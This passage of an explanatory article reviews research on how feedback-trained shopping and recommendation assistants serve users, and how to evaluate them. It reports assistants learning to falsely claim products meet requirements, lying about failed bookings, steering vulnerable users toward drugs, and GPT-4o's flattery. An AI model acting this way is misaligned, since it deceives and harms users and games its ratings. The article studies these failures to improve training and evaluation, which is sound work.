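The false claim leads to a score of −1, while an honest "none of these has 8K" leads to 0. In another case, two televisions had 8K, priced at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. The assistant trained on immediate ratings recommended a third television at $1,010, with no resolution listed.

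The paper defines two values that an evaluator might put on a conversation:

V_foresight = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with *s* drawn from b(s | z)

V_hindsight = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with *s* drawn from P_W(s)

EU is the utility a person can expect, given their preferences θ, their state of mind *z* after the conversation, and the true state of the world *s*, such as which televisions have 8K. The two values differ only in where *s* comes from. In the foresight value, it comes from *b*, the person's beliefs after talking to the agent, while in the hindsight value it comes from P_W, a simulator of the world that doesn't depend on what the agent said.

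If the false claim leaves the shopper 95% sure that the cheapest set has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

| Assistant's answer | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| "This one has 8K" | 0.90 | −1 |
| "None of these has 8K" | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who judges by foresight prefers the false answer, and preference training then makes such answers more likely, even if nobody intends this. The agent influences *b* with every sentence, so any training that rewards a high foresight value also rewards optimistic claims.

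### What training did to the assistants

Liang and colleagues tested this in three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each task had three options, each with a price and eight features. A listing could confirm a feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the customers and evaluated the service.

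For each setting, the simulated customer visited two shops and said which had the better service. This produced 11,000 preference pairs per setting, split into 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. The researchers kept another 1,200 examples for testing. With immediate feedback, the customer judged straight after the chats. With partial hindsight, the customer first learned whether the chosen product met the requirement.

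The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Customer rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A rating of 0.97 means that nearly every customer gave five stars. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of these customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. On average, they would have been better off buying nothing. Ratings rose and utility fell during training, which is good evidence that the training itself caused the harm.

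With immediate feedback, PPO did more harm than DPO, probably because PPO can find new ways to please customers during training. Satisfaction also rose while utility fell for restaurants and courses.

The success of hindsight feedback is less surprising than it looks, because the customer learns whether the product has the required feature, which is most of what the utility score measures. The size of the drop in scores with immediate feedback is harder to dismiss, because these were short conversations about plainly listed facts that an assistant should have been able to get right.

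### What real shoppers thought

In an online study, 200 people then used a version of Llama-3-8B trained by DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Each person got one shopping task and a requirement, asked the assistant about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product.

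| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row alone gives a service no reason to prefer either assistant. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well those people did.

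The study used ten scenarios with pre-written replies, and nobody spent their own money. Many people saw the same replies, so the 200 participants provide less independent evidence than the tiny p-values suggest, although the hindsight-trained assistant did consistently better across scenarios. The study shows that the kind of feedback used in training affects how well an assistant serves real people, but not that immediate feedback made the original model worse for them, because there was no untrained assistant for comparison.

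In a separate check on the simulated customer, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the simulator agreed with the majority on all ten. This is encouraging, but a simulator that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it on all ten scenarios in about one of every 18 such checks.

### Did the dishonesty spread?

The researchers also gave the shopping assistants general tests of truthfulness, with no further training. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B.

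| Test | Original | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, average accuracy on hallucination tasks | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| TrustLLM, answers shifted by the user's preferences (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| HaluEval, spotting false answers to questions | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval, spotting false summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |

The hindsight-trained model also scored higher on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, than the model trained on immediate feedback. Most of the changes are small. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise false statements, which depends on knowledge as much as honesty, so the immediate-feedback model's fall to 50% could partly reflect a general loss of ability from training on a narrow task. But the hindsight-trained model's training was equally narrow and it showed no decline, so the type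 of feedback probably made some difference.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a systematic shift towards indifference to truth in Liang and colleagues' assistants trained on immediate feedback. Because it reused their models, it adds new measurements but isn't an independent replication.

### Why an imperfect simulator can still help

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and deliberately giving people bad advice to see what happens would be unethical. RLHS therefore uses a language model to simulate the customer's decision and its outcome. The evaluator sees the simulated outcome before choosing the better conversation, and the resulting preference pairs are used for DPO or to train a reward model, as usual.

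The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for honesty to score higher than a false claim. Suppose it wrongly reports that the television has 8K in 20% of cases. The false claim then scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, still below the 0 for honesty. The agent can't raise that 20% by sounding more confident, because the simulator doesn't use the agent's claims to determine what the television can do.

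An experiment supports this argument. Llama-2-7B trained with PPO reached a true utility of 0.12 when it simulated the outcomes itself, 0.18 when a 70-billion-parameter model simulated them, and −0.71 when it was trained on immediate feedback.

The argument fails when the simulator's errors favour particular products. If the simulator always overestimates one brand's reliability, the agent learns to recommend that brand, without needing to deceive anyone. The simulator in these tests only had to check a listed feature, which is much easier than predicting whether a refrigerator will last ten years or a course will lead to a job.

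Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a limited view of the future can mislead an evaluator. If the evaluator sees *N* steps of the outcome, the steps after that can change the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 if the evaluator sees no later steps, about 1.1 if it sees 20, and about 0.05 if it sees 50. The bound covers only what happens after the last step the evaluator sees, not mistakes in the steps the simulator shows.

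Partial hindsight also leaves out the options the customer turned down. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained assistant said the $950 one was the only match, and the customer bought it. The racks did adjust, so the customer saw no reason to complain, but they had overpaid by $180, giving a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. Hindsight also can't settle whose judgement should count if a purchase changes the buyer's preferences.

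### Learning whom to mislead

An earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), found more alarming behaviour in Llama-3-8B after repeated training on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The training used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons between pairs.

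In one task, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. People gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This is harder to catch than a false confirmation, since a sensible adviser might say the same thing.

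In another task, simulated users described personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only some of them gave good ratings when the model encouraged them to give in. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, this model scored no worse than before. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

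The simulated users' ratings were designed to be exploitable, so the study doesn't show how many real people would reward such advice. It does show that average satisfaction is a poor safeguard, since the model can treat 98% of users well and still harm the rest. This matters particularly for recommendation agents, because their profiles and preference memories contain the kind of information that would help a model identify trusting customers.

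Live services have since trained on similar signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to attract "Love" reactions and tested live, with at least a million prompts per version. Versions that gave these reactions more weight in training received more of them, but the version with the most weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily.

A more serious failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Because the company had changed several things at once and gave only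 an early assessment of the causes, it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B are small, old models, and none of the newer studies covered here repeats the RLHS training on a current model. But research from 2026 tests parts of the argument on more recent models.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different personas by changing its instructions, without any training. When a user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer, the ordinary model was accurate 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for a version told to put accuracy above agreement and 8.7% for a strongly flattering one. About 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written.

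People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, so training on their ratings would tend to make a model less accurate. However, the flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, so adding flattery may not raise ratings once a model is reasonably agreeable. The study is good evidence that people can prefer a less reliable assistant, but it found no sign that this preference made their work worse in these tasks, since users of the accurate version wrote no better emails.

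Researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if people's comparisons favour agreement, a reward model learns to score agreement highly and training then amplifies it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, when a model learns to predict text and imitate example answers. Both could be right, since preference training can strengthen a tendency it didn't create. The fall in the shopping assistants' utility during training shows that immediate feedback can do harm regardless of where sycophancy begins.

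### Would returns and retention correct it?

A shop might argue that it doesn't need a simulator because it trains on returns and customer retention rather than star ratings, and so already has real hindsight. People return televisions that turn out not to have 8K, and customers who feel cheated stop coming back.

The human study partly supports this. The two assistants' first ratings were almost the same, but their regret rates of 64% and 23% would have made them easy to distinguish. Returns are a good signal when a fault is obvious and the product is easy to send back.

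Returns are a poor signal when the customer never discovers the mistake. The buyer of the $950 dishwasher has no reason to return it. If an assistant talks someone out of a trip, there is nothing to return.

A delayed signal, such as returns, corrects the agent only if training gives enough weight to the customer's loss, and profit after returns may not. Suppose 100 shoppers want an 8K television and the shop has none. An honest assistant sells them nothing, while a dishonest one sells 100 sets and 64 customers return theirs. If the shop makes $150 on each set kept and loses $40 on each return, it earns 36 × $150 − 64 × $40 = $2,840 from the dishonest assistant. Each return would have to cost the shop more than about $84 before the honest assistant became more profitable.

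Retention is even weaker evidence. Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran A/B tests that included ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The results looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI doesn't say how long the tests ran, so they may have ended before any disappointed users could leave. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which suggests that longer measurements might have helped. But people may also keep using a service that is bad for them, as the party guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example keeps eating crisps.

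The best test of whether people correct bad advice for themselves comes from real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to look for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

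The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for distortion | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values, often with regret | Well below average |

People rated the advice lower when they realised it had hurt them, for instance after sending a message Claude had drafted and feeling that it "wasn't me". People who had come to believe something false were mostly still pleased. This is roughly what we would expect if hindsight helps only when people discover the harm. However, the ratings cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to give them, so they don't show how the same people would have rated better advice.

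Delayed signals are worth using, but they can't replace checking whether the advice was right. A shop could do this without waiting for a return, by comparing the assistant's claims about each television with the specifications.

### When the quality score doesn't move

Scoring an agent's recommendations instead of user satisfaction may still miss the harm. *Sell Me This Stock* describes agents that recommend shares over 23-turn conversations, using tools to look up market data and recording each client's risk tolerance. The researchers ran every conversation twice, once with accurate data and once with data they had tampered with. The models weren't trained to please users, so the experiment is about what a score can miss, not why agents flatter.

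An earlier version of the work, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues' *AgentDrift* (2026), reports that each share has a risk score from 1 to 5. The tampering changed a score of *r* to 6 − *r*, so Tesla, the riskiest share, looked like one of the safest. The researchers counted a turn as unsuitable if any recommended share's risk score exceeded the client's limit, which is 2 for a cautious client.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an NDCG of 0.744 with accurate data and 0.723 with false data. Four of the seven models in this version scored higher with the false data. NDCG did not reflect the problem because each share had the same relevance grade for every client, so replacing Verizon with Amazon hardly changes the score, even if Amazon is far too risky for the person asking.

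To remedy this, Wu and colleagues set a share's relevance to zero if its risk exceeds the client's limit. Suppose a cautious client should get two safe shares, each with a relevance of 1, and the agent replaces the first with an equally relevant share that is too risky. Ordinary NDCG stays at 1, but the adjusted score falls to 0.63/1.63, or 0.39. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the adjusted score fell from 0.467 to 0.290 when the data were false. Personalising the relevance grades without an explicit penalty for risk didn't reveal the problem.

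*Sell Me This Stock* reports unsuitable advice in 65% to 99% of turns across eight models, but that range overstates the effect of the tampering. In the earlier version, 46% to 78% of turns were already unsuitable with accurate data, partly because the models had only ten shares to choose from and a single risky share made a turn count as unsuitable. The paper's finding that NDCG is insensitive is better supported.

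Asking the agent to check itself didn't solve the problem. When it reread the tool data, it saw the same false figures. When a frontier model compared the figures with what it already knew, it flagged the tampering in at least 99% of turns, yet its recommendations were no more suitable overall. *Sell Me This Stock* concludes that a safe service needs to test suitability against data the agent can't influence. Hindsight simulation depends on the same kind of independence. In finance, a program can check recommendations against a client's stated risk limit, but a listener who asks for dinner music hasn't stated a limit to check the playlist against.

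## How can anyone tell whether such an agent serves its users?

When a listener asks for a dinner playlist without stating a limit that the music service can check, the service needs other evidence that the playlist was good. It can replay old logs, simulate listeners with software, run a live experiment, or ask people afterwards. The cheaper tests mostly measure how well the agent predicts what people did under the old system.

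### Replaying old logs

In a replay test, a program hides an item that somebody chose and checks how highly the recommender ranks it. Scoring the whole catalogue takes a lot of computation, so researchers often have the recommender rank the hidden item against a small random sample instead. AgenticRec uses 19 other products.

A random sample contains few serious rivals. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) gives a formula for how much easier this makes the test. If the right item ranks *R*th among all *N* items, its chance of reaching the top *C* against *S* random items is

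P = Σ_{i=0}^{C−1} (R−1 choose i) · (N−R choose S−i) / (N−1 choose S)

Each term is the probability that exactly *i* of the sampled items outrank the right one. The table applies the formula to a catalogue of 10,000 songs and a sample of 19.

| True rank of the right song | Comes first among 20 | In the top ten of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 97% |
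| 5,000 | Almost 0% | 50% |

A recommender that always ranked the right song 100th overall would still put it first in 83% of these tests, though hardly any listener scrolls that far. AgenticRec put the right CD first 29.9% of the time. A recommender that always ranked the right CD about 615th out of 10,000 would match that figure, although AgenticRec's own ranks presumably vary a lot.

Sampling can also make the worse recommender score higher. Suppose recommender A ranks the right song first for half its listeners and 5,000th for the rest, while recommender B always ranks it 100th. With ten places on the screen, A shows the right song to half its listeners and B to none. In the sampled test, B ranks the right song first 83% of the time and A only 50%. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) found that sampling changed the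 order of real recommenders, and that larger samples gave results closer to those from the full catalogue. Statistical corrections exist, but Li, Jin and colleagues note in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) that they can still be very inaccurate for the top few places, which matter most.

An agent can search the full catalogue with its ordinary tools. The tester can then check whether the hidden song is in the list the agent returns, so nobody has to score all 10,000 songs.

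Searching the full catalogue doesn't fill the gaps in the logs, though. Suppose 30 songs would have suited the dinner equally well and the log contains one of them. A perfect agent that picked ten of the 30 at random would include the logged song only a third of the time. An agent that copied the old recommender might well score higher with worse songs. The test also has to stop if the agent asks what the parents like, because the log contains no reply. Replay helps catch a new version that has suddenly got worse, but it gives little evidence of whether a version is better for people.

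### Having a language model compare the lists

*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (Bonin, Heuillet and Durand, 2025) uses a language model to compare recommendation lists that no user has seen. The model is given what someone liked in the past and two complete lists of ten items, and predicts which list would suit that person better. Combining these predictions across many users gives a ranking of recommenders. The method is meant to screen candidates before a live test, and the paper calls it "not a replacement for A/B testing".

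The researchers tested 35 configurations of Qwen2.5, DeepSeek and Mistral models as judges, using data on Spotify playlists and news clicks. They measured how often each judge preferred the list that scored higher against the user's log. The score was mostly NDCG, with some weight on diversity, novelty and serendipity (pleasant surprises). They also checked whether each judge's choices were consistent.

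| Check | What a consistent judge does |
|---|---|
| Irreflexivity | Declares a tie when the two lists are identical |
| Asymmetry | Picks the same list when the order is reversed |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C |

A version of DeepSeek trained on mathematics agreed best with the logs, scoring 0.66, where random guessing would score about 0.5. But when it compared two identical playlists, it almost never rated them equal, so something besides the songs must have been affecting its ratings.

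Asking the judge six times works better. It must choose a list each time, three times with the lists in one order and three times in the other, and a 3–3 split counts as a tie. A judge that always picks the first list therefore produces a tie instead of favouring either list. This method raised every model's combined score for accuracy and consistency.

A judge that is right 66% of the time can still be useful if its errors are random. Suppose 60% of listeners prefer the new agent's playlists. The judge would favour the new agent in 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.4, or about 53%, of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons the standard error is only half a percentage point, small enough to distinguish 53% from an even split. But if the judge systematically favours famous artists, more comparisons won't remove that bias. The 66% also measures agreement with a score from old logs, not with live listeners,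 so it has the same problems as replay.

The judge's correctness correlated negatively (−0.50 to −0.69) with the gap between the two lists' scores. Taken literally, this means that the judge erred more often when one list was clearly better, although Bonin and colleagues present it as a sign of reliability.

They also ranked six recommenders under three definitions of quality. Two standard methods that reweight logged behaviour did very well when quality meant accuracy (rank correlations of 0.80 and 1.00) and badly when it meant diversity (−0.40 and −0.20). They praise the judge's correlations of 0, 0.40 and 0.40 for their stability, but a ranking unrelated to any of the three definitions would be just as stable.

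### Calibrating a simulated listener

A simulated user that holds a conversation can go wrong in more ways than a judge can. Lin and colleagues list the calibration of such simulators as an unresolved problem in evaluating recommendation agents. They recommend testing a simulator's remarks separately from its behaviour, because it can make convincing complaints about piano music but still skip songs at an unrealistic rate.

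Small errors also build up in long simulations. If 97% of real listeners return each week, about 21% are left after a year. A simulator that puts the weekly figure at 98% predicts 35%.

The most direct way to check the simulator is to simulate A/B tests that the service has already run and see whether it predicts their effects. This requires many old tests, because with only ten, a simulator that guessed at random would name the right winner in at least eight about 5% of the time. Even a simulator that passes may fail on requests unlike those in the old tests, which probably include typed requests made on behalf of someone's parents.

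### Judging the whole trajectory, and the agent's share of it

A good playlist can come out of a bad process. The agent might choose bossa nova because it misread a web page, or explain its choice by mentioning something private in front of the guests. Lin and colleagues therefore propose scoring the full trajectory on eight separate measures. For the dinner request, they might look like this:

| Measure | What to check |
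|---|---|
| Recommendation | Did the music suit the meal? |
| Interaction | Did the agent ask about the parents only when it needed to? |
| Generated text | Is the explanation clear and useful? |
| Grounding | Does the catalogue support what the explanation claims? |
| Tools | Did the filter for explicit lyrics run, with valid settings? |
| Memory | Did the agent record bossa nova as the mother's taste? |
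| Safety | Did private details stay private? |
| Cost | How long did the request take, and what did it cost? |

Nobody has a settled way to combine eight scores into one verdict. If they were added up, a charming explanation could make up for a song full of swearing, so it seems better to treat some scores as conditions that every playlist must meet. A tester can also remove evidence, such as the note about the mother. An agent that still claims to know her taste is making it up, when it should ask about her or leave her out of the explanation.

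Isolating the agent's contribution is another unresolved problem. A/B tests often compare a new feature with its absence, as Melo's did, so the gain might come from the text box, the language model, the explanations or the planning. It would help to add a third group that gets the same text box and language model, but with one search and one ranking instead of an agent's loop.

Silent fallbacks can distort even that comparison. Suppose the agent's tools fail in 40% of sessions and the service uses its ordinary ranker instead. If those sessions gain nothing, an overall gain of 3% means a gain of 5% in the sessions the agent handled. The overall gain could also mean that the agent handles only the easy requests.

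### What a live experiment leaves out

An A/B test is the best way to find out what a change causes, because it assigns users at random, but it only works for the outcomes it measures. Listening time includes playlists that people didn't bother to turn off. Retention includes people who stay because their playlists are saved there or because their family shares a subscription. Neither measures the effect on the parents, who don't have an account.

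The length of the test matters as much as its size. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the usual rate of some outcome and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. It gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the conventional 5% significance level.

Suppose 80% of listeners are normally satisfied, 2% of the agent's notes go out of date each week, and an out-of-date note lowers satisfaction by ten percentage points. After two weeks, about 4% of notes are out of date and average satisfaction has fallen by 0.4 points. Detecting a drop that small would take roughly 163,000 listeners per group. After 26 weeks, 41% of notes are out of date, satisfaction has fallen by 4.1 points, and about 1,500 listeners per group would be enough. A service that wants to detect drift should therefore plan a six-month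 test rather than add more listeners to a two-week one.

Measuring regret depends more on asking at the right moment than on waiting a long time. If answers are independent, about 25 people per group would be enough to detect a gap as wide as the one between the two assistants in the RLHS study, provided they were asked after learning the outcome. For the dinner listener, that could be Monday morning. Testing whether the agent has learned anything from the first dinner takes longer, because the parents have to visit again. For listeners whose parents visit monthly, the test needs at least two months after the last person joins.

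In long tests, the unhappiest users leave, which makes those who remain look more satisfied, so the analysis has to include everyone originally assigned. If both groups' feedback trains the same model, each version also gradually learns from the other group's feedback, and the difference between the versions shrinks.

### Early signals for late outcomes

Spotify has a partial answer to the wait. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, wanted to recommend new podcasts that people would still be playing two months later. They define the reward as the number of days, out of the 60 from the day someone discovers a show, on which that person listens to it:

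R = Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_60

Each Y is 1 if the person listened that day and 0 if not. A sample of 8.77 million such records contained 26 million listening days, or about three per person including the first. The first play is therefore a poor guide to lasting interest, but if the service waits 60 days, it has no information about recent shows.

Their method uses each day's listening as it arrives:

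1. A statistical model learns from older shows how early listening relates to the 60-day total.
2. For a new show, it starts with a broad estimate of the average reward and narrows it daily.
3. To choose a recommendation, the system draws one plausible value for each show from its current estimate and recommends the show with the highest draw. Uncertain shows therefore still get a chance.

Predictions were fairly accurate after ten days, and better with more listeners per show. The theory gives a bound on regret, which here means the reward lost by not recommending the best show, and calculates how much such early feedback reduces it. The paper's simplest case has one early signal and one late reward, with a correlation of ρ. With a very large number of early signals and no late rewards yet, the bound is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). The reduction is small unless the correlation is high. A correlation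 of 0.5 lowers the bound by 13%, while 0.8 lowers it by 40% and 0.95 by 69%.

Spotify ran a large A/B test comparing a recommender that used this feedback with one that didn't. Zhang and colleagues report a significant benefit, and the company now uses the idea in its main recommender.

The forecast relies on the past relationship between early and late behaviour, and a new agent can change that relationship. Suppose 100 people replay a dinner playlist within ten days, and 60 of them still use it after two months. A new agent writes more enticing descriptions, and 120 people replay the playlist early. The model forecasts 72 lasting users, but if the extra 20 people were only curious, the actual number is still 60. Detecting this error requires following some listeners for the full 60 days after every major change. Even the full reward only counts days of listening, so it doesn't measure whether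 people are glad they listened.

### What shoppers did in 2026

*Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) provides evidence on shopping from outside the services' own tests. It linked people's conversations with five assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to their later browsing at 20 large retailers. Of the answers that named a specific product, 2.07% led to a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% in the same people's earlier weeks. On days when people opened any product page at the named store, 44% saw a product from their own answer, while 1.5% saw one from a similar answer given to somebody else.

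After answers that recommended a store or product, 89% of visits showed no sign of coming through the assistant's link, and more than half followed a web search. Shops therefore can't see most of the assistant's influence, and a developer who judges the assistant by clicks on its links will miss it too.

The study, by employees of the company Scrunch AI, is observational and has no purchase data, with the sample size withheld as commercially sensitive. It proposes evaluating assistants by the share of their answers that lead to such a visit. This share measures influence well, but a false claim that a television has 8K would probably raise it too. The study also proposes a causal test that randomises which of several suitable products an assistant names. That test would be more useful if it also followed people long enough to show whether they kept what they bought.

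Surveys suggest that people use these assistants to narrow their options before deciding for themselves. In a January survey of 322 US consumers, at most 11% would let AI decide what to buy in any category, while 31% would let it narrow the choice of household supplies (Gartner, 2026). *Many online shoppers using AI assistants but some have walked away* (Retail Technology Innovation Hub) reports a survey of 2,000 UK and US consumers for the technology company Nosto. Of those who had received irrelevant suggestions, 69% had at some point given up on an assistant and searched elsewhere. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports another survey in which some people regretted following the advice.

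*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026), a Scripps News story, reports "new research" in which consumers rejected about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggested. The figure is second-hand and deserves little weight without the original study's method. It's also hard to say whether six in ten is bad, since a shopper who happily buys one of five suggested products has rejected 80% of them. For a playlist, where people hear the songs one after another, the same rate would be a serious failure.

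### A test plan for the dinner-music agent

The sample sizes and limits in this plan are suggestions. Before release, the team could run four tests, in order of cost:

1. *Replay.* Give the agent 3,000 real requests that it never trained on, with the full catalogue. A program checks for invented songs and, where the request rules them out, explicit lyrics. If there are no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.1%.
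2. *Sabotage.* Take 300 of those requests and crash the search tool, delete the note about the mother, or plant a false preference in a web page. People read the complete trajectories.
3. *Screening.* Have a language model compare playlists from the candidate versions, six times per pair and in both orders. Before using it, check it against past A/B tests. Use it only to drop weak candidates.
4. *Real dinners.* Randomly give about 1,000 volunteers the old search, a single search by the same language model, or the full agent. Ask on the night and again on Monday whether they would choose that music again, and ask a guest too. If about 70% normally say yes, 340 dinners per group can detect a ten-point difference.

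After release, the same three groups continue for a year with separate models and memories. A small fourth group gets unpersonalised music to show how much tastes change without the agent.

| When | What to check | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | Explicit lyrics, invented songs, delays, silent fallbacks | Withdraw the agent if any rate is clearly above its level before release |
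| Day 10 | Forecast of 60-day use | Compare versions, but don't expand on this alone |
| From day 60 | Actual use, and Monday answers after a second dinner | Expand only if the agent beats the single search |
| Every model update | The same 1,000 held-back requests | Block an update that loses old abilities |
| Every month | Ask a random sample of users whether an old note is still true | If over 10% are wrong, have the agent recheck old notes |
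| Months 6 and 12 | Everyone first assigned, including those who left, and changes in taste against the unpersonalised group | Ask people whose tastes moved whether they are glad of it |

If 20% of people normally regret the music, the Monday question needs about 1,000 answers per group to detect a rise to 25%. If one person in ten replies, that takes 10,000 invitations per group. A service with millions of listeners can do this every quarter without asking anyone twice.

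The team should also decide before launch which result takes priority if they conflict. For this agent, it should be the Monday answers. If listening time rises by ten minutes but more people wish they had played something else, the team shouldn't expand the agent's use.
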